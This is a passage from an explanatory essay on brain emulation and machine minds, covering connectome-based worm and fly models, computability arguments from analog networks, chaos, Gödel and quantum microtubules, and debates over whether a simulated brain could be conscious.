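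The effect may be weaker in mammals, where peptides have further to drift. In the worm, at least, modellers could start to include it. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez et al., 2023) combines gene expression with data on which peptides bind to which receptors to produce a draft map of the peptide signals, which form a dense network.

### The fly

The best-known success for simple units is a model of the fruit fly's brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons as integrate-and-fire units, which obey two equations:

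dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the unit's voltage, V is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input from other units. T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When an excitatory unit fires, it raises g in each unit it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse. An inhibitory unit lowers g by the same amount. A unit fires when v reaches −45 millivolts, and then resets. Under these equations, around 160 excitatory synapses have to be active at the same moment to make a resting unit fire.

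Every unit has the same constants. Shiu's group took them all from earlier work except the 0.275 millivolts. They chose that value so that sugar sensors firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's proboscis for feeding, to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

In the largest test of the model, researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, to see whether the proboscis lifted. The model predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, 4 lifted it. The model was therefore correct for 101 of the 106 types, but because so few types had any effect, answering "no" every time would have been correct for 92. It is more impressive that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that lifted the proboscis, with one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions that the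 researchers could check, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding this test.

The model's success depended on the real wiring. When the sugar sensors fired, MN9 responded in every run with the true connection weights, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled weights. The model also predicted, surprisingly, that a group of taste neurons researchers had linked to salt attraction would suppress feeding, except when the sugar was strong. Experiments on flies confirmed both parts of the prediction.

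Some of the model's errors point to what it leaves out. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so inhibiting one usually does nothing. In a real brain, shutting down an active inhibitory cell can let the cells it was inhibiting fire, which may be why the model missed the effect of a neuron called Phantom. The model also missed the role of a neuron called Usnea. Suppressing a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides had an effect on the fly similar to that of silencing Usnea altogether.

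The worm model's test was much harder than the fly model's, so its negative R² doesn't contradict the fly model's 91%. The worm model had to predict the size of the response for thousands of pairs, whereas the fly model mostly had to give yes-or-no answers about circuits that run from a sense organ to a movement. Shiu's group doesn't expect the fly model's firing rates to be accurate.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, applied the same equations and constants to a connectome of 172,433 neurons that also includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. They set success criteria in advance for 15 pathways with known functions, and seven pathways met them in full.

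One pathway that the model failed to reproduce controls the escape jump. A neuron called the giant fibre drives the jumping muscle's motor neuron partly through gap junctions, direct electrical links between cells. The model included the 13 chemical synapses between the two neurons but not the gap junctions, and the signal died out. When the researchers added a connection by hand to represent the gap junctions, the signal got through.

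The model also simulated smell poorly, but perhaps only because some of its parameters were wrong. In a fly, an odour activates 5% to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which help the fly learn about smells. In the model, any odour activated about 68% of them, mostly the same ones. Reducing the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value largely fixed this. The automated method for identifying neurotransmitters had also labelled a large inhibitory cell as excitatory.

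Minnick's group connected the network to a simulated body, using fixed rules to turn smells and approaching objects into sensory firing, and motor firing into steps. The virtual fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources hidden behind walls. It reached only 18% when the researchers shuffled the neurons' partners, and 2% when they replayed the same leg commands with the senses off. So both the wiring and the feedback from the senses matter. But the rules for the body are crude. One steering neuron turns a real fly towards the side the neuron is on, but the extra leg activity it causes in the model turns the virtual fly the other way.

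### Training the missing numbers

Another approach is to copy the brain's wiring and use training to set the unknown properties of its neurons and synapses. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did this for the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike, which left 734 unknown values for the cells' reaction times, resting voltages and synaptic strengths. They set these values by using backpropagation to train the network to track motion in video clips, without any recordings of brain activity.

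The group trained 50 versions of the network and compared the ten best with recordings from 26 earlier studies. The median prediction of the ten was right for all 32 cell types whose preference for light or dark was already known. The versions also correctly identified T4 cells as detectors of moving bright edges and T5 cells as detectors of moving dark edges. The full set of results required both the detailed wiring and training on the task. With the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the network still predicted light and dark preferences well, but it predicted cells' preferred direction of motion poorly. When it was trained with only a coarse map of which cell types connect, it predicted activity poorly.

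All this worked without gap junctions, neuromodulators or even spikes, which many neurons in this part of the fly's brain don't produce anyway.

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained an artificial network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice, without modelling the brain's wiring. The network's shared core learned from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice, which watched more than 900 minutes of video in total. The network predicted each neuron's activity from the video and the mouse's eye position, running speed and pupil size.

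Neurons don't respond identically each time to the same stimulus, so even a perfect model could not predict every recording exactly. Wang's group divided the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by the correlation expected from a perfect model. For mice outside the original eight, they kept the core fixed and fitted only the parts specific to each animal. With less than 30 minutes of recordings per mouse, the typical neuron's score was above 0.65. The square of 0.65 is about 0.42, so the model captured a little under half of the predictable variation. It also predicted responses to patterns unlike anything in its training, such as drifting stripes and moving dots, though usually less well.

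This shows that an ordinary artificial network can learn much of how a mouse's visual cortex responds to video. The mouse's neurons could still be complex, because the artificial units don't correspond to individual cells. Beniaguev's group used hundreds of such units to imitate a single rat neuron.

### What a good or bad fit can show

A model can fit recordings well even if it omits an important mechanism, because its other parameters can compensate. Suppose a neuron's response to an input x is (1 + m)wx, where w is the strength of the synapse and m is the level of a neuromodulator. If m stayed at 0.5 during all the recordings, a model with no neuromodulator could match them perfectly by using a weight of 1.5w. If the animal then became alarmed and m rose to 2, the true response would be 3wx, but the model would still predict 1.5wx.

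Something similar may be happening in Wang's model. Pupil size varies with arousal, so the network could learn some of the effects of noradrenaline without representing noradrenaline. Removing running speed and pupil size from the inputs reduced its accuracy by only 2.8%, but the mice were held by the head and watching a screen. The group also recorded activity only about six or seven times a second, so a good match can't show whether the timing of spikes to the millisecond matters.

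Different mechanisms can also produce nearly the same performance. Lappalainen's 50 networks had the same wiring and learned the same task, but they differed in the behavior of a cell called T4c, which responds to upward motion in a real fly. The cell responded to upward motion in one group of networks, to downward motion in another, and to no particular direction in a third. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The error was less than half a percent higher in the networks where T4c responded to downward motion than in those where it responded to upward motion, and only recordings from real flies could show which direction was correct.

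Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) took this to an absurd extreme in *The digital sphinx*. They connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good actions, to train an artificial network that translated the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's six legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, even though worms have no legs. The researchers call the result "biologically meaningless". A flexible enough translator can make almost any network look like a working brain. This is a reason to prefer tests like Minnick's, where nobody trained the network and shuffling its wiring ruined the result.

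A bad fit is just as easy to misread, since the model may have the right mechanisms but the wrong numbers. Lappalainen's group showed this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They treated each network as if it were a brain, mapped its connections but not their strengths, and trained a copy with the same connections on the same task. Activity in the copy had a correlation of 0.85 with activity in the original when 10% of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80% did. The original networks had no biological mechanisms for the copies to leave out, so the low correlation came entirely from not knowing the connection strengths. With rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation rose above 0.9 at every connection density.

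Removing a mechanism from the animal, or adding it to the model, is therefore more informative than looking at the fit alone. Randi's group used mutations to disrupt peptide signals in worms, and certain responses disappeared. This result is persuasive because it doesn't depend on whether the simulation had the right connection strengths.

### What has anyone emulated?

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. Under the minimum standard in their web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, an emulation must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome, represent differences between cell types, and run at the timescale of spikes. An emulation that meets this standard can use simple point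 neurons, and it might still be a bad one.

By that standard, probably no one has emulated a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that in 2026 the company Eon Systems said it had connected a complete emulation to a virtual body. But the brain model Eon published is based on Shiu's, in which every neuron has the same electrical properties, and Eon had not released the part that connects it to the body. Later that year, people posted videos of fly connectomes playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. In some, a separate trained program played the game and the connectome was irrelevant.

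Researchers mostly lack data. Nobody has recorded at least 95% of the individual neurons in any animal's brain at once. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain in a larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm. Randi's group covered nearly every neuron in the worm's head, but only by combining recordings from many animals. Researchers rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same individual, and most connectomes don't show which receptors and ion channels each cell has. Large-scale measurements of neuromodulators and neuropeptides are even scarcer.

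Mapping the wiring of nervous systems has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would still cost $7 billion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. So far, the largest densely mapped piece of a mouse's brain is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons, less than 0.2% of the total.

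Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. They propose measuring the wiring, activity and chemistry of the same individual worms, zebrafish larvae and flies to find out which details matter before anyone tries to emulate a mammal. Computing power is a lesser obstacle for now. Researchers have already simulated simplified neurons at close to the scale of a human brain, but the largest piece of human brain mapped synapse by synapse is about 0.00007% of the whole.

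## Can a brain compute anything a digital computer cannot?

A non-computable process in the brain would be a permanent obstacle to brain emulation, while better maps and more computing power could eventually remove the other obstacles. Critics of AI have looked for such a process in the brain's continuous signals, in chaos, in mathematical insight and in quantum physics.

### Computability and speed

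A function pairs each possible input with one output. It is computable if a single program stops with the right output for every input. The definition sets no limit on time or memory, so a function can be computable even if the calculation would take many billions of years. Campero and colleagues point out that Turing, Alonzo Church and John von Neumann described computation in different ways but arrived at the same set of functions. Faster chips and better programming languages do not expand that set.

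Turing proved that no program can tell which programs stop. If a program H could do it, a programmer could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D then runs for ever if H answers "stops", and stops if H answers "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, it does the reverse of whatever H predicts, so H gets at least one case wrong.

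This limit also applies to quantum computers. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and physicists describe n qubits with 2ⁿ numbers. An ordinary computer can store those numbers and update them step by step, to any accuracy. Describing 30 qubits takes about a billion numbers, which fit on a good laptop, but describing 300 takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer may therefore be far faster at some problems, such as finding the factors of very large numbers, but an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could solve them too. If the brain were a quantum computer, it might be impractical to simulate, but it still couldn't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't in principle.

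Quantum measurements also give random results, which no program can predict. But engineers can attach a source of random numbers to a computer. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that fair coin tosses don't enlarge the set of functions a machine can reliably compute.

### Continuous signals

A neuron's voltage can take any value within a range, whereas a digital computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. In the 1990s the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann, partly with Eduardo Sontag, worked out what networks whose units feed back into each other could compute if their numbers had unlimited digits. With ordinary fractions as weights, these networks compute exactly what Turing's machines compute, but when the weights can be any real numbers, including those with infinitely many digits, some of the networks compute functions that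 no digital computer can.

The answers are stored in one of the network's weights. All programs can be put in a numbered list, and the weight in binary is 0.b₁b₂b₃..., where bₙ is 1 if the nth program stops and 0 if it doesn't. The network copies this weight into a unit and doubles it, which moves the first digit in front of the point. It reads that digit, subtracts it and doubles again. Starting from 0.101, for example, doubling gives 1.01, so the first digit is 1. Subtracting it leaves 0.01, and doubling gives 0.1, so the second digit is 0. After n steps the network has read the answer for the nth program. It only reads answers that were already in the weight, and nobody knows how to make such a weight.

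Noise limits this method because each doubling also doubles any error. If random disturbances shift the value by one part in a million, the error is about as large as the signal after 20 doublings. Only about 20 binary digits are usable, and a digital computer can store that many.

Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved a general version in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (1998). Their model of noise covers networks of spiking neurons as well as simpler artificial ones. They showed that even an arbitrarily small amount of such noise reduces an analog network to the power of a machine with a fixed, finite number of states. Such a machine is less powerful than a Turing machine, which has unlimited memory. Siegelmann's result is sound mathematics, but real neurons are noisy, so it is poor evidence about brains.

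Some people who think the brain does something non-computable doubt that continuity explains it. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński note that neurons release neurotransmitter in whole packets, so a theory of continuous computation cannot be based on the chemistry of synapses.

Campero and colleagues cite another result that seems to favour analog machines. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that some differential equations, which physicists use to describe continuous change, have solutions that no digital computer can calculate. In one of their examples, a computer can calculate the starting shape of a wave to any precision, but not its height at a certain later moment. The example depends on ever finer wrinkles in the starting wave, and noise would blur these in any real medium.

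### Chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow into large ones. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), argue that consciousness depends on chaotic interaction between the brain, the body and the environment, while engineers design computers to suppress chaos. Computers also round numbers, which adds to the drift Piccinini described in simulations of chaotic systems.

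A process can be chaotic and still computable. One example is a rule that starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). If one run starts at 0.3 and another at 0.3000001, the gap between them roughly doubles at each step, and after about two dozen steps the runs are unrelated. But a programmer who knows the exact starting number can follow the true path for 1,000 steps by keeping about 1,000 extra binary digits. Nobody can do this for a brain because nobody can measure its starting state precisely enough.

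The two runs also have similar long-term statistics. Each spends about a third of its steps below 0.25, as does almost every other run. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, make the same point about weather. A forecast goes wrong within weeks, yet climate models reproduce the long-term statistics, and simulated hurricanes have realistic sizes and speeds and form an eye. Chaotic systems don't behave arbitrarily, because their dynamics keep them within a limited set of paths. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that a digital simulation might still miss something crucial about a brain, but they ask anyone who thinks so to name it and test it. For intelligence, at least, the test is whether the simulation fails at some task that the brain can do. Whether continuous dynamics might matter for consciousness even without such a failure is a separate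 question.

### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), used a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that mathematicians can do something no program can. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a computer can apply. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write an arithmetic statement G that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F is consistent, F doesn't prove G, so G is true.

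The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some program F produces exactly the statements about arithmetic that a mathematician can establish.
2. The mathematician knows that her own reasoning is sound, so she knows that F is consistent.
3. She can follow Gödel's proof, so she can establish that G is true.
4. But F cannot prove G, so F leaves out something she can establish. This contradicts step 1, and no such program exists.

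In 1960 the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave what is now the standard reply, that step 2 assumes too much. From Gödel's proof she can conclude only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can usually prove that much itself. To conclude that G is true, she must also know that F is consistent, and mathematicians can be wrong about this. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, but in 1902, when his second volume was about to appear, Bertrand Russell wrote to him pointing out a contradiction in the system. F would also be a complete description of how a person does mathematics, so it might be too long and complicated for her to check, or even to recognise as a description of herself.

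Penrose answered that individual mistakes don't matter, because mathematicians can correct them, and that he meant the conclusions they could in principle put beyond doubt. *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) gives a second version of his argument, in which a mathematician supposes that she is F and derives a contradiction. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that the contradiction comes from assuming she can know her own reasoning to be sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not she is a program, so it makes more sense to reject it than to reject the assumption that she is F.

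People can see that some systems are consistent even though those systems cannot prove their own consistency. Programs can prove such systems consistent too. For example, standard set theory proves that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, and a computer that follows the rules of set theory can print the proof. Neither a computer nor a mathematician can prove that set theory itself is consistent without assuming something stronger.

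### What AI's proofs show

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found it with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

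This doesn't refute Penrose. His claim concerns truths that people can establish but that cannot be proved in a given formal system. Lean is a formal system, so a computer can in principle find a proof of anything Lean certifies. A simple program could list every possible text in order of length, check each one, and eventually find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though this would take far longer than the age of the universe. Claude found a proof in a practical amount of time, which is a matter of speed rather than computability.

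Because Claude runs on digital chips, the proof does count against a looser idea that people often take from Penrose, that discovering deep mathematics requires an insight no computer can have. Someone could still credit Alpöge, who described guiding the approach until Claude overtook him near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A result from December is harder to explain that way. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), a post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes how an internal Anthropic model found a counterexample that settled a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and proof checkers accepted a formal version. If the model absorbed human insight from the mathematics it read in training, as a defender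 of Penrose could argue, then a digital computer can store that insight as numbers and use it to prove something new.

None of this shows that human mathematicians work by computation, since a machine can prove the same theorem in a different way. But the argument for non-computable thought requires an example of something that people can prove and no program can, and nobody has found one.

### Quantum effects in microtubules

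If Penrose is right about mathematicians, some physical process in their brains must be non-computable. Quantum computation would not be enough, for the reasons above, so he looked to quantum measurement, which nobody fully understands. A quantum object can be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as two positions. A measurement finds it in only one of them, and in standard quantum mechanics which one is random. Penrose proposed that superpositions also collapse into one state on their own, because an object in two positions bends space and time in two ways at once. He also proposed that the outcome of this collapse is non-computable rather than random.

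With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, Penrose then proposed a place in the brain where this could happen. Microtubules are hollow cylinders about 24 nanometres wide that act as scaffolding inside cells. Their walls consist of a protein called tubulin, which can change shape. In the theory, known as orchestrated objective reduction, many tubulins share a superposition of shapes until it collapses after a time

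t = ħ / E

where ħ is a constant of quantum physics and E is the gravitational energy needed to separate the two arrangements of mass. Each collapse is a moment of experience, and it influences when neurons fire.

More tubulins mean a larger E and a quicker collapse. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) explains that Penrose and Hameroff first chose a collapse time of 25 milliseconds to match brain waves at 40 cycles per second. This requires about 20 billion of the brain's some 10¹⁹ tubulins. In 2014 they adopted a much shorter time of about 10⁻⁷ seconds. They explained slower brain rhythms as beats between microtubules that vibrate at slightly different rates, much as notes of 440 and 442 cycles per second played together pulse twice a second. A superposition is easier to preserve for this shorter time, but it must include about 10¹⁵ tubulins. By Ma and Wang's figures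 for the whole brain, that is all the tubulin in roughly ten million neurons.

#### How long could a superposition last?

Superpositions are fragile. When a nearby particle interacts with the object, it carries away information about which state the object is in, and the superposition is lost to any practical use. Physicists call this decoherence, and engineers often cool quantum computers to near absolute zero to slow it down. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly it would happen in a warm brain. For a microtubule, his estimate of the time was

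τ ≈ 4πε₀a³√(mkT) / (Nq²s)

Here a is the distance to the nearest ion in the surrounding fluid, m is the ion's mass, T is the temperature, N is the number of charges in the superposition, and s is the distance between its two alternatives. q is the charge of one electron, and the other symbols are also physical constants. With about 1,000 charges and a separation at least as large as the microtubule's width, the superposition lasts about 10⁻¹³ seconds. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would involve about a million ions and last 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. The brain processes in question take 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ seconds.

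Hagan and colleagues, including Hameroff, agreed that whole neurons are not in superpositions but said that Tegmark had tested the wrong model of microtubules. He considered a wave in two places at once along the tube. In their theory, tubulin's atomic nuclei move by only about their own width, so the separation s is some ten million times smaller and the decoherence time τ is that much longer. After also adjusting for how charges and water around the protein weaken electrical forces, they calculated that the superpositions last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They calculated 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds if a gel of the protein actin surrounds a bundle of microtubules and keeps ions away. They objected, too, that Tegmark's formula gives shorter times at lower temperatures, the opposite of what experimenters see.

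The reply is fair about s, because a critic should use the theory's own numbers. But without the gel, the revised time is still hundreds of times shorter than the 25 milliseconds the theory originally required. It is long enough for the later version of the theory, although Hagan's group calculated it for single microtubules, not for a state spread over millions of neurons. The shielding gel is a proposal, and the group did not measure it protecting a quantum state.

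Tegmark also argued more generally that even if some undiscovered process could stay in a superposition for a long time, it would decohere as soon as it affected firing neurons. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, reject that broader conclusion. They agree that Penrose and Hameroff's theory is incompatible with decoherence, but suggest a quantum theory of the brain in which decoherence replaces gravitational collapse. That might preserve a role for quantum physics, but it gives up gravitational collapse, the part of the theory that was supposed to be non-computable.

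Researchers have since measured some quantum effects in microtubules outside the brain. When light excites tubulin, the energy moves about 6.6 nanometres along the microtubule. The anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane cut this distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres, according to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026), which argues that microtubules are the main target of anaesthetics. But all three distances are shorter than a single unit of tubulin, which is about 8 nanometres long.

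*Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (Gassab, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment in which replacing atoms with magnetic versions of the same element changed how quickly tubulin assembled in a dish. The result suggests that the spin of particles affects the chemistry, but other laboratories have not yet repeated it. Gassab and colleagues describe quantum computation on the scale of thought as speculative.

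The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed a different site, the nuclei of phosphorus atoms inside clusters of calcium phosphate. His theory predicts that calcium injections will counteract anaesthesia in mice to a different degree if the calcium nuclei are magnetic. In an experiment Ma and Wang describe, the injections worked equally well whether or not the nuclei were magnetic.

#### Do anaesthetics work through microtubules?

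If consciousness depends on microtubules, drugs that stabilise them might make animals harder to anaesthetise. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this in eight rats. They put each rat in a chamber with the anaesthetic gas isoflurane and timed how long it could still turn over when placed on its back. After an injection of epothilone B, which binds to microtubules, the rats could do so for 69 seconds longer on average. The people timing the rats did not know which ones had received the drug.

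However, every rat had its drug-free sessions first, so by the time it was on the drug it had breathed more isoflurane and might have developed a tolerance to the anesthetic. The researchers' most cautious estimate was that tolerance could add 40 seconds, although other estimates from their data showed no tolerance. When they left out eight outlying measurements, the 95% confidence interval for the increase was 12.8 to 43.0 seconds, nearly all of it below 40 seconds. In four other rats that never received the drug, the time also rose by 69 seconds, over about 70 days. The drug may well have had an effect, but its size can't be determined from this experiment.

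Ma and Wang report that *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice* (Li, You and colleagues, 2025) broadly replicated the finding with other drugs. *Conscious active inference II* (2025), from the laboratory that ran the rat experiment, calls this a dramatic confirmation. The replication makes a link between microtubules and isoflurane more likely, but the link need not involve quantum effects. Neurons transport supplies along microtubules, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that disturbing this transport could weaken synapses and reduce activity throughout the brain.

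Isoflurane has several other targets. In the mainstream account, described in *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals* (2026), the gas mainly strengthens the effect of GABA, a neurotransmitter that inhibits neurons. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (2025) identifies another target, a channel that releases calcium inside cells. The researchers altered one building block of this channel so that isoflurane no longer activated it, and mice with the altered channel resisted the anaesthetic. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (2026) reviews evidence that defects in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, change how sensitive worms and mice are to such gases.

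Ma and Wang recommend recording optical signals from microtubules alongside brain waves, to see whether the signals fade as an animal loses consciousness and whether ordinary thermal noise could explain the change. A positive result would support a quantum theory of consciousness, but it would not show that the brain does anything non-computable. For that, collapse would also have to follow a rule that no program can reproduce, and none of these experiments tests whether it does.

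## Could a computer do what the brain does and still not be conscious?

If everything the brain does is computable, a large enough computer could in principle simulate a person's brain and behave as that person would. The philosopher John Searle argued that the computer would still not have a mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched. Searle thought consciousness was a biological process like digestion. A simulated stomach digests no food, and he thought a program could likewise copy the steps of consciousness without producing it.

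However, some simulations are real instances of what they simulate. When a program that imitates a pocket calculator answers 4 to 2 + 2, it has added the numbers. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, contrast a simulated tikka masala, which is not a meal, with digital currency, which is real money. A simulated storm leaves out the moving air and water that make up a storm, whereas simulated addition keeps the relation between numbers that makes it addition. Searle's argument therefore works only if consciousness is more like a storm than like addition, which is the point in dispute. Some people reply that a simulated person would get wet in a simulated storm, but Seth notes that this assumes a simulated person can feel anything.

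Intelligence is more like addition, in that it is mostly about what a system can do. Seth therefore accepts that an accurate enough simulation of intelligence may count as intelligence. So even if Searle is right about consciousness, that need not limit what AI can achieve.

Searle also argued that computation depends on how people interpret a machine, but consciousness does not. Campero and colleagues describe a circuit that outputs 5 volts when both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for 1, the circuit computes AND. If 0 volts stands for 1, the same circuit computes OR. Whether someone is in pain surely doesn't depend on how an onlooker labels voltages. Functionalists such as the philosopher David Chalmers reply that consciousness depends on the pattern of cause and effect, including what the circuit would have done with other inputs. Changing the labels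 doesn't change that pattern.

### Life and the regulation of the body

Biological naturalists agree that consciousness needs something biological, but they disagree about what. In a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Christian de Weerd finds several definitions of the view in use. Under a strict definition, only living things can be conscious. Under a looser one, the laws of nature make some biological property necessary for consciousness, but a machine that isn't alive might have that property.

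Seth defends a strict version, and his argument starts with perception. He favours a theory that the brain constantly guesses what is causing the signals from the senses. It compares the signals it expects with the ones that arrive, and adjusts the guess to reduce the error. Our experience, on this theory, is the brain's current best guess.

The brain also makes predictions about the body, but it often has to deal with errors in those predictions differently. Suppose it predicts a temperature of 37°C and senses 36°C. Changing the prediction to 36°C would remove the error but leave the body too cold. Instead, the body shivers until its temperature matches the prediction. Seth thinks emotions and moods are how this kind of regulation feels. That would explain why they feel good or bad, while sight presents us with objects in space.

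A thermostat corrects errors too, and programmers can easily write prediction into software, so Seth bases his argument that software isn't enough on what happens inside cells. A living cell keeps rebuilding its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this autopoiesis, or self-production. A computer doesn't produce itself in this way. In an animal, regulation extends from behaviour down to this chemistry, and Seth sees no line between the process and the material that carries it out.

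Seth links perception and metabolism with the free energy principle, a mathematical theory that living things survive by keeping prediction errors low. Metabolism also reduces a quantity called free energy, but this is a physical energy, whereas free energy in perception is a statistical measure. Seth suggests that the two are in some sense the same, but acknowledges that researchers still debate what the equivalence means.

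The connection between emotion and regulation is plausible, and it may explain much about why human experience is the way it is. But it doesn't show that a system with no life to maintain would have no experience. Seth finds it easier to defend the claim that we can understand consciousness only in light of our nature as living things than the claim that only living things can be conscious, and he says his overall case is not watertight.

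### Chemistry and large-scale rhythms

The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes the role that a part plays from the mechanism that plays it. An AND gate, for example, can be made of electrical circuits or water pipes, which do the same computation through different mechanisms. According to Block's "meat hypothesis", consciousness may depend on the mechanisms beneath the computation as well as on the computation itself. Chandaria and colleagues explain that we can't tell whether the roles or the mechanisms matter just from knowing that people are conscious, because people have both. A sophisticated AI is a good candidate for consciousness if the roles matter, but a simple animal with neurons like ours is a better one if the mechanisms matter.

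Block suggests one mechanism, the combination of electrical signals within neurons and chemical signals between them. His evidence comes from comb jellies, soft-bodied sea animals that may belong to the earliest branch of the animal family tree. During at least one stage of life, their nervous system is entirely electrical except where it meets the outside world. Comb jellies are not strong candidates for consciousness, whereas the branch with electrochemical nervous systems led to humans. But this compares only two branches, which differ in many other ways. Chemical synapses may also have helped by allowing more flexible computation, in which case a computer could get the same benefit without the chemistry.

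The mechanisms might also turn out to be computations on a smaller scale. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* reports Block's reply that if we keep looking at lower levels, we eventually reach something that isn't computational. That may be true, but it's equally true of a laptop, which runs on the movement of electrons. The existence of a non-computational level leaves open whether consciousness depends on it.

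The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith puts more weight on activity that spreads across the brain. Waves of ions in the fluid around neurons help drive the brain's rhythms, and he suggests that such large-scale patterns may be important to the unity of experience. A digital computer can simulate these waves, but only as changing numbers. No wave travels through the chip, and engineers design chips to prevent that kind of interference. The simulation therefore lacks something necessary for experience if experience depends on the physical wave, but if all that matters is how the wave changes the firing of neurons, programmers can include that effect, as they can with the brain's electric fields.

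### Physical cause and effect

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, makes no special case for biology. It identifies consciousness with a physical system's power to affect itself as a whole, and measures that power with a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, the calculation has three steps:

1. Work out how strongly the system's present state constrains its past and future states.
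2. Divide the system into parts wherever this does the least damage to those constraints.
3. Measure how much the division destroys. That amount is Φ.

Suppose two switches, A and B, each copy the other's position at every step. If we cut the connections between them, we can no longer use either switch's position to predict anything about the future, so Φ is greater than zero. If each switch only copies itself, the cut changes nothing and Φ is zero. Φ is also zero if A controls B but B never affects A, because the theory allows us to cut in just one direction, and a cut from B to A changes nothing.

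Two machines can therefore give identical outputs and differ greatly in Φ. Chandaria and colleagues describe a network of four on-off units with feedback between them, whose Φ is 391.25 in the theory's units. A computer made of 117 units that reproduces the network's output exactly has a Φ below 6. Proponents expect that an ordinary computer simulating a brain would also have a much lower Φ than the brain itself, because the processor physically carries out simple instructions in sequence, even though the software may represent billions of neurons affecting one another.

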